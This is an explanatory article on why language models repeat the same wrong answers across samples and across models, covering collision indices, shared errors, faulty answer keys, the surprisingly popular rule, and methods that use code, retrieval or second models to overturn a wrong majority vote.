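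Althoubi's collision index is the chance that two different wrong samples for a question, picked at random, give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, then

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose two of eight sampled answers are right and six are wrong, with four of the wrong answers being 36 and two being 30. The index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 14/30, or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six wrong answers were 36, and 0 if no two matched.

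The next table shows the average index and the share of questions the model got mostly wrong (at most three of eight samples right).

| Test | Model | Collision index, off | Collision index, on | Mostly wrong, off | Mostly wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH500 | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
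| AIME | 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 | 0.594 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 | 0.748 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 | 0.771 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

(AMC is another math competition, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test with ten options per question.)

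Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, the index would rise in all ten by chance about one time in 1,000, though the comparisons aren't fully independent.

These averages cover different questions, because the index can only be calculated for questions with at least two wrong samples. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B had that many on 117 questions with reasoning off but only 25 with it on. Those 25 could have an especially tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions with at least two wrong samples in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, with a median rise of 0.124. Most of these rises are too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the evidence comes from all nine being in the same direction.

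A higher index doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more likely to choose its most common wrong answer over the right one. In the earlier average-speed example, 48% of samples gave the tempting answer, 32% gave the right one and 20% contained scattered slips, so two wrong samples match about half the time. If longer reasoning removed every slip and the other answers kept their proportions, 60% of samples would give the tempting answer and 40% the right one. All the wrong samples would then match, but the tempting answer would still have 1.5 times as many votes as the right one. Althoubi didn't test whether a drop in slips explains the rise in the index.

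Reasoning also made voting less important, because the share of questions that the models got mostly wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On MATH500, a vote among eight samples removed 31% of Qwen3-8B's errors with reasoning on and 32% with it off. With reasoning on, wrong answers agreed more often, which made voting less effective, but there were fewer hard questions, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Single answers were still much more accurate with reasoning on.

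The harm from matching errors should be clearest when one to three of the eight samples are right, because the right answer can then win the vote only if the wrong answers are split. For Qwen3-8B, the vote was right on 6.7% of such questions with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For Qwen3-32B, it was right on 14.9% with reasoning on and 20.1% with it off. There were too few of these questions to rule out chance as the reason for the differences.

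### Weighting votes by confidence

A right answer that appears in a minority of samples could win if those samples counted for more. In confidence-weighted voting, a program gives each sample a confidence score and picks the answer with the highest total. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) calculates that a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy with a plain vote, but fewer than 10 if right answers count twice as much as wrong ones. If 60% of samples give the misconception and 40% give the right answer, the right samples need an average weight more than 1.5 times as large to win.

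Actual confidence scores rarely differ that much between right and wrong answers sampled for the same question, partly because models write even their wrong answers with near certainty. This helps explain why weighting votes by confidence didn't clearly improve on plain voting in Althoubi's tests. In the few cases where the two kinds of vote disagreed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3% of the time.

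The probability of the answer tokens can even be misleading. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signals of confidence. For Qwen3-8B, a high answer probability counted in favor of the answer being right when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on.

Training a model to state its confidence helps a little. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a plain vote over 16 samples was right on 78.59% of trivia questions and a confidence-weighted vote on 79.05%. Choosing the right answer whenever any sample contained it would have scored 87.19%, so weighting achieved only about 5% of the possible gain.

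Althoubi's negative result covers weighting but not methods that discard samples, such as *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which removes low-confidence chains before the vote. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a chain of thought short, has the model finish it again, and uses whether the answer stays the same as its signal. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, chains with correct answers reached the same answer again more often than chains with wrong answers in all 20 combinations of model and test, though in some the signal was barely better than chance.

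### When does reasoning correct a shared error?

Reasoning can overturn an early preference if it turns up a fact that contradicts it. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 at first favored an answer based on the rules of Python 2, an old version of the programming language. At step 38, its reasoning included the fact that the question was about Python 3, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer. Math competition problems offer many chances for this kind of correction, which may be why reasoning helped Qwen3 so much on AIME.

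Reasoning is more likely to reinforce an error when the model lacks the fact it needs or finds reasons to dismiss the one that matters, as some reasoning models do with altered puzzles. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its share of flagged pairs. The model often declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget, but sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no" with the larger one. Longer reasoning usually helped with false premises, however.

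It isn't known whether reasoning also makes the wrong answers of the largest models more alike. Althoubi's models had at most 32 billion parameters, and eight samples per question give only a rough estimate of the answer distribution. Cost is one obstacle to larger tests. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* describes a failed attempt to include three reasoning models through paid online services. One was unavailable, another answered only 65% of the time within 16,384 tokens, and the third never finished within 4,096. Outside researchers can count commercial models' repeated errors, but without access to the models' internal states, they usually can't check whether the answer came before the reasoning.

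## Do different models share the same wrong answers?

In Opper's February 2026 test, 33 of 53 models wrongly recommended walking to the car wash in all ten runs. But that question has only two possible answers, so any two models that get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. Questions with more possible answers are a better test of whether models share a misconception or just fail on the same question.

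### The Colombian law benchmark

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Each model answered every question once at temperature 0, and the models were right 74.6% of the time on average. All 15 were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

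The paper doesn't define this percentage exactly, and its chance level depends on the definition. The percentage could be how often two wrong models chose the same option, or the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option. The table shows what each measure would be if wrong models chose at random among the three wrong options.

| Number of wrong models | 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
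| Chance that two of them match | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Average share on the most popular wrong option | 67% | 63% | 56% | 46% |

The second measure is higher because one option is always the most common, even if only by luck. A question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%, which could inflate the average. Still, 87% is well above chance on either definition.

The evidence in *ADAGE* (2026) is weaker for this reason. It tested 14 models on four-option questions about proverbs and measured agreement among their wrong answers on a scale from 0.33, when they are evenly spread, to 1, when they are all the same. Agreement was above 0.50 even in Amharic, where the models' accuracy was close to guessing, and the paper takes this as a sign of shared weaknesses. But if ten of the 14 models were wrong and guessing, the most popular wrong option would get about 49% of their answers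 on average by chance.

In the Colombian test, a majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 15 models with the same average accuracy had made independent errors, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so the models tended to fail on the same questions. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which would make it useful to someone who didn't know in advance which model was best. The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is therefore too strong.

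At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure is very little evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively know the answer.

### Why another comparison found little overlap

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap in the self-consistent errors described earlier. Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample on some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

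The two percentages have different denominators. The 87% covers only models that were already wrong. The 9.6% covers all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including questions that Llama answered correctly. To count as a match, Llama also had to be wrong, repeat one answer in every sample, and repeat the same answer as Qwen. Suppose Llama was wrong on 40% of the questions, repeated a single answer on 40% of those, and matched Qwen on 60% of what remained. The overlap would be

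0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 9.6%

These three rates are invented, but they show that two consistently wrong models can agree frequently even when their overlap by this measure is low.

The answer format also affects whether models share wrong answers. Tan and colleagues had models write their own answers to trivia and science questions, so a wrong answer could be any name or term. A multiple-choice question limits wrong answers to a few options, often designed to be tempting. In *VakyArth* (2026), a test of implied meaning in Indian languages, some of the wrong options gave the literal meaning of a remark. Models that answered wrongly chose the literal meaning 59.1% of the time, against 33.3% expected by chance.

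Multiple choice, however, makes it less likely that every model fails a question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested a large group of models on 79 GPQA Diamond questions in two formats. With the options shown, each question got a correct answer from at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79 (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With four options, some model in a large group will probably guess right. Five AI judges graded the written answers, so grading errors could explain some of the difference, although the judges usually agreed.

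Chen's result shows how often all the models fail, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. Errors in longer texts may overlap less. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. It found major errors in 150 passages. Only one model made a major error in 132 of these, and no passage had major errors from all four. The count includes only translations flagged as outliers, so it may leave out some shared errors.

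### Overlap across hundreds of models

In the largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards to calculate how often each pair of models agreed when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
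| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The Hugging Face figure is lower, but it is a larger multiple of chance because most of that leaderboard's questions have ten options. On both leaderboards, almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Ding also found 50% to 71% agreement on shared errors between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from the letters each model tends to choose.

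When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall. In the researchers' regression on HELM, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. It was only 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. On Hugging Face, it was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

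Shared errors aren't confined to multiple choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and measured each error in powers of ten. Across 529 questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and those of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59. If ρ is the correlation, averaging *N* answers is worth about as much as averaging

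*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.7. Using different models helps, but far less than the number of answers suggests.

Some of this correlation arose because every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This alone would have made their errors match to some extent, even if the models shared no knowledge of the particular questions. With this trend removed, the correlation between two models' average errors on a question was still 0.60 to 0.69.

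### Why would models share errors?

The most obvious explanation for shared wrong answers is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its common mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as one reason why the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes/no questions. It also suggests similar training on human ratings and similar architectures, but doesn't test any of the three. The correlations are less striking than they look, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Three models that always forecast 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

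Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for causes in the results of 130 models on two multiple-choice tests. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers corrected for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions should agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. (The researchers used the probabilities that models gave to the options, not just their final choices.)

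Similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar sets of example answers. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also compared a Falcon model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, with ordinary transformers. Before instruction training, the Mamba model was more similar to Falcon's own transformer (0.06) than to Llama or Mistral models (0.01 to 0.02). They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data. After instruction training, though, the most similar pairs were Falcon's transformer with the Llama and Mistral transformers (0.16 to 0.17), while the two Falcon models were less similar to each other (0.11). The comparison includes too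 few models to separate the effects of architecture and training data.

Models may also share wrong answers because developers train some models on other models' output, which can pass on errors. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this, but that wouldn't remove the effect of training on a competitor's output. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 97% for two Llama models with a known common origin. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the Google and Writer models, and shared web text alone is unlikely to produce such close agreement.

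Models of similar ability may also make similar errors, whichever company developed them. When Hossain and colleagues used models as judges, errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and open ones was only 0.07. The Colombian law study also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company, but it counted agreement on right answers too, which would group accurate models together even if their errors differed.

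Models sometimes favor a wrong answer because of the options themselves. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, with the passages removed and the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too, leaving only the options, GPT-4o still strongly preferred the same answer for one of the three, so that preference can't depend only on a false belief about the question.

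A preference for certain answer letters could have a similar effect. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options and found such a preference across 24 models, but most of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain much of the agreement between larger models.

### When the answer key is wrong

Models can also appear to share a misconception when they are right and the answer key is wrong. Bradley found examples in the results of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions. On 160 questions, no model's answer matched the key. All 37 models chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did on six others. Six of those seven questions had either a wrong key or more than one right option.

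Across the 160 questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%. Bradley considers the faulty questions exceptional, but near-unanimous agreement on an answer marked wrong is still a reason to suspect the answer key.

The hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark don't clearly show that models share false beliefs about Colombian law. Of the five that every model got wrong, the researchers classified one as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine. A third depended on a document that the models hadn't received. On the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific one. Another question, which only one model got right, had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

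Faulty answer keys can also make stronger models' errors look more alike. Suppose that 2% of the questions on a test have a wrong key and that two models answer all of those questions correctly. Suppose also that when both models are actually wrong, they give the same wrong answer 40% of the time.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked wrong because of the key | 2% of questions | 2% of questions |
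| Both genuinely wrong | 20% | 3% |
| Genuinely wrong with the same answer | 8% | 1.2% |
| Apparent agreement when both are wrong | 10 / 22 = 45% | 3.2 / 5 = 64% |

The stronger pair seems to share more misconceptions, although its genuine errors are no more alike. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. Most models should get faulty questions "wrong", and Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on questions that most models get wrong.

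Vendrow and colleagues' audit of school-math tests showed that how much faulty questions matter varies from test to test. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their estimation questions as possibly having a wrong answer key, but removing these changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

Anyone counting shared misconceptions should therefore check the most common answers before treating them as errors. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to check them all by hand. The researchers reviewed all the wrong answers from some of the models, and checked every remaining answer that appeared at least six times to see whether it also fitted the clues.

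Removing every question on which models unanimously disagree with the key would also remove the misconceptions that all of them share. One of Bradley's seven questions had no such fault. An expert who hasn't seen the models' answers could check the key without being swayed by their agreement. Checking some questions on which the models agree with the key would also help. If the person who wrote the key held a popular false belief, models that repeat it would score as correct, and the misconception wouldn't be counted.

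## Can a wrong majority be detected or overturned?

Suppose a model answers "yes" 200 of the 300 times it is asked the same yes/no question. The counts would be the same whether "yes" was the truth or a misconception, so no rule that uses only the counts can tell a right majority from a wrong one. Overturning a wrong majority requires other information, such as a forecast of the vote, another model's answer, the output of a computer program or a reliable document.

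### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule for crowds of people in which each voter gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will vote. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this often also know that most others will get it wrong. Prelec and colleagues compared this question with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In their idealized model of the two questions, the votes and the voters' confidence are identical:

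| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

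The voters in this model know that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% if it weren't, but they aren't sure whether it is. Each voter predicts an average of the two figures, weighted by confidence. For a yes voter, this is 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67%, or 86%. Yes gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the rule gets both questions right. No rule based on votes and confidence alone could get both right, because votes and confidence don't differ between the two questions.

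The rule assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false, and that voters know roughly how the vote would split in each case. Some voters must therefore have evidence for the truth. Voters' forecasts of the split must also be informative. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out in an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that if everyone predicts an even split on a yes/no question, the rule returns the majority answer.

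With real people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 questions. It made 48% fewer errors on questions about state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most of the average forecasts were close to an even split.

### Tests of the rule on language models

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to TruthfulQA, the test of popular false beliefs. There were no votes or forecasts in this version. For each of the answers listed in the test, the program calculated

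score = *P*(answer | question) / *P*(answer | "?")

and picked the answer with the highest score. Dividing by the probability after a bare question mark penalizes answers that are common regardless of the question. For example, Amsterdam is a more likely guess than The Hague for almost any question about a Dutch city, but the Dutch government has its headquarters in The Hague.

With LLaMA-2 7B, picking the most probable answer gave 34% accuracy, and using the score gave 58%. The score corrected 313 answers and made 120 correct ones wrong. Much of the gain may have come from offsetting the effect of answer length, because long answers usually have lower probabilities than short ones. Adjusting for length alone gave 54%. The score also did badly on some kinds of question, such as those labeled "misinformation", where the expected answer was often "I have no comment" and accuracy fell from 75%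 to 8%. The experiment used only early models (GPT-2 and LLaMA-2) without post-training.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) later tested the surprisingly popular rule on votes from four models at a time, estimating the models' forecasts from how their answers matched on other questions. The rule did worse than a majority vote for all 16 combinations of models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options, but better for 15 of 16 on UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two responses. Ties may explain part of the advantage on UltraFeedback, because four voters often split evenly between two options and the majority vote then picked at random.

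Ai and colleagues also prove that the rule has a smaller expected advantage than majority voting. Their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is known, and that every model does at least as well as guessing. These assumptions largely exclude shared misconceptions, which the rule was designed to handle. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the rule than the proof is.

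Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models directly what percentage of language models would answer yes. In 19 combinations of model and test, the rule's accuracy was within about 6 percentage points of a majority vote's, and it was higher about as often as lower. They also pooled five models on 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time. They conclude that the difference between votes and forecasts tended to favor the wrong answer on this test. But the individual models' majority answers were right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing a plain majority vote would have been right about as often.

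In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four models judge 871 code reviews. The surprisingly popular rule and several related rules were all about one point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test that included TruthfulQA questions showed the same pattern. The models' forecasts of how others would answer did improve the match between stated confidence and accuracy, so they may be more useful for judging how far to trust an answer than for choosing one.

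### Why models may lack an informed minority

A person who says that Philadelphia isn't the capital of Pennsylvania has usually learned something that the majority hasn't. Samples from one model all come from the same weights and the same question, so a correct sample differs from the others only in its random draws, not in the knowledge behind it.

In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' test, the forecasts also came from a separate prompt, so a forecast couldn't depend on the answer a sample had given. Suppose 90% of a model's samples give "walk" as the answer to the car wash question, and the model predicts that 95% will. The rule correctly switches to "drive". But if 90% of the samples answer another question correctly and the model again predicts 95%, the rule rejects the right answer. The result depends on whether the model's forecasts are too high or too low, which has little to do with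 which answer is true.

Different models can answer different questions correctly, so a group of them could contain a minority with the right answer. However, models often share wrong answers, and a model with the right answer also has to predict that the others will get it wrong.

### When the right answer is among the samples

Some methods try to pick a better answer from the samples the model has already given. These can only work if at least one sample is right, which was true for 43% of the wrong majority votes in Ma and Zhang's test on competition math. The other 57% could only be corrected with a new answer.

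Even when the right answer is among the model's sampled answers, trying to find it can lower overall accuracy. Suppose a majority vote is right on 95 of 100 questions, and a reviewing method corrects two of the five errors but spoils 4% of the right answers. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) found that most direct methods, such as asking the model to review its answers, often made a strong majority vote worse.

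They therefore kept the majority answer unless new samples from the same model favored the runner-up strongly enough. In some of these samples, the model first stated what the question was asking and then solved it. In others, it received one possible interpretation of the question and worked out the answer again. The program then calculated

Δ = log[(*b*₂ + 1)/(*b*₁ + 1)] + *r*_f log[(*f*₂ + 1)/(*f*₁ + 1)] + *r*_g log[(*g*₂ + 1)/(*g*₁ + 1)]

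where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the original votes for the majority answer and the runner-up, and *f* and *g* are the counts from the two kinds of new sample. The weights *r*_f and *r*_g are the shares of new samples that gave either of these two answers. The program switches to the runner-up if Δ is positive.

In one example, the original vote was 18 to 4 for a wrong answer. Two groups of new samples favored the runner-up, by 13 to 8 and by 4 to 0. With both weights set to 1 for simplicity, Δ = −1.335 + 0.442 + 1.609 = 0.716, so the program switches to the runner-up. The four samples in the second group count for more than the original 22 votes because the formula uses the ratio between the counts, not their size.

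Across three models and three math tests, the method never lowered overall accuracy. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on high-school math by about 4 points, roughly 22% of the gain possible from perfect choice among the samples.

A minority answer can also come from a different model. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote was two to one on 686 of these, and the minority was right on 175 of the 686, or about a quarter. Always siding with the minority would therefore have spoiled far more answers than it corrected. Asking another language model to judge the debates also spoiled more answers than it corrected.

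The researchers had more success with a small classifier trained on 22 features of the debates, such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new arguments. Of the changes it made that affected whether an answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. But they tuned its threshold separately on each of the six tests to maximize the gain, so it might do less well on new questions. It also needs training examples with known answers, and eight of its features came from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments.

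### Overriding the vote on math problems

Ma and Zhang's *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (November 2026) compared getting a new answer from more reasoning by the same model, from Python programs that it wrote and the researchers ran, and from reasoning by a second model. The researchers first took majority votes over 16 samples from three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. They then collected eight further attempts at each problem using one of these methods, and replaced the majority answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one.

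The table shows how many votes per 100 each method corrected and how many it spoiled, both when at least five of the eight attempts had to agree and when all eight had to. We calculated some of the figures from the paper's other results.

| Source of the new attempts | Corrected, 5 of 8 | Spoiled, 5 of 8 | Corrected, 8 of 8 | Spoiled, 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 0.7 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
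| Same model, programs | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| More accurate second model | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Less accurate second model | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | about 0 |

More reasoning by the same model hardly ever changed the answer. When the original vote was wrong, in 31% of cases at least five of the eight new attempts repeated the wrong answer, and in 65% no answer appeared five times. Programs repeated the wrong answer much less often (11%), but in 29% of cases fewer than five of them produced a usable result.

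Requiring six programs to agree, rather than five, gave the best balance. It corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and turned no correct vote wrong. This doesn't show that programs are safe in general, because they changed few votes. When all eight programs had to agree, the changes came from only eight different problems.

Ma and Zhang tested whether writing a program helps only because it makes the model approach the problem differently. In a smaller test with gpt-oss-20b, they either ran the model's programs or asked it to predict what the same programs would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions changed no answers. This suggests that running the code matters, though the changes involved only five problems.

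The more accurate second model corrected the most votes, but the first model's vote may be unnecessary when such a model is available. Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a vote over eight samples from Qwen3-30B alone was right 84.0% of the time.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives more support for combining models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the answers, agreement among models from different developers was a better guide to the correct answer than that model's own vote, by 6.6 points on GPQA and 4.8 on OlympiadBench. This doesn't show that the group beats its best member, and agreement can't remove errors that all the models share.

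Giving better models more weight can correct some shared errors. Ai and colleagues weight each vote by log[(*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)], where *K* is the number of options and *x* is the model's estimated accuracy. With four options, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 3.3 and one with 70% accuracy gets 1.9, so the better model can outvote one of the weaker ones but not two. On MMLU questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, these weights raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. Weighting can't help with samples from a single model, because they would all get the same weight.

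A second model can also check the first model's argument instead of voting. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), such a checker can spot an invalid step without being an expert in the subject. It is less likely to catch an answer based on a confident false belief, because the argument may contain no invalid step.

### Remedies for particular errors

Code suits questions about letters and numbers. In Python, "strawberry".count("r") returns 3, because the program works with letters, not tokens. But a small mismatch between the question and the code can produce a new error. Python treats capital and lowercase letters as different, so counting "d" in "DEEPSEEK" returns 0. A program that compares 9.11 and 9.9 as decimals finds that 9.9 is larger, which is wrong if they are version numbers.

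Code also can't correct a wrong method. A program that takes the plain average of the two speeds on a round trip will run without errors and still return the wrong answer. If most of a model's programs use the same tempting method, they will return the same wrong answer. Ma and Zhang's results support using code for competition math, but the two researchers didn't test letter counting.

For popular myths, the program can look up evidence and add it to the prompt. Koopman and Zuccon's 2025 experiment suggests that this can help, although they supplied the passages themselves instead of testing a search engine. All four models accepted fewer psychological myths when given passages against them, but most accepted more when given passages in favor. Retrieval can therefore create errors if the search finds a page that repeats the myth. If that page is in the prompt for every sample, the samples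 may all contain the same mistake, and a vote won't remove it. Kumar and Chopra found the same risk in 2026. GPT-5.4 and several other models often followed a wrong answer when it came from a supposedly verified source.

A model can restate the conditions of an altered puzzle before solving it, to give the changed detail more weight. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In the 2025 study by Jang and colleagues, telling Qwen3-32B to follow altered math problems as written recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In Jo's 2026 test, setting out the situation and the task first usually led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the right answer on the car wash question.

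A model asked to restate a modified puzzle before answering it may dismiss the change and restate the familiar version, as one model did with the infertile rabbits. Asking a model to list conditions can make it apply conditions that aren't there, as happened with GPT-5.4 on everyday questions. Similarly, prompts that tell a model to check for false premises lead it to reject sound questions.

A program also has to decide which answers to check. It can easily recognize a request to count letters, but a myth or an altered puzzle may look like any other question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating expected agreement as a warning sign that a question needs a search, a tool or a person. Agreement alone would flag far too many answers, because an accurate model's samples agree on most questions and are usually right when they do. A probe of a second model's internal state can help narrow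 down which answers to check, but it needs labeled examples and access that commercial developers rarely give.
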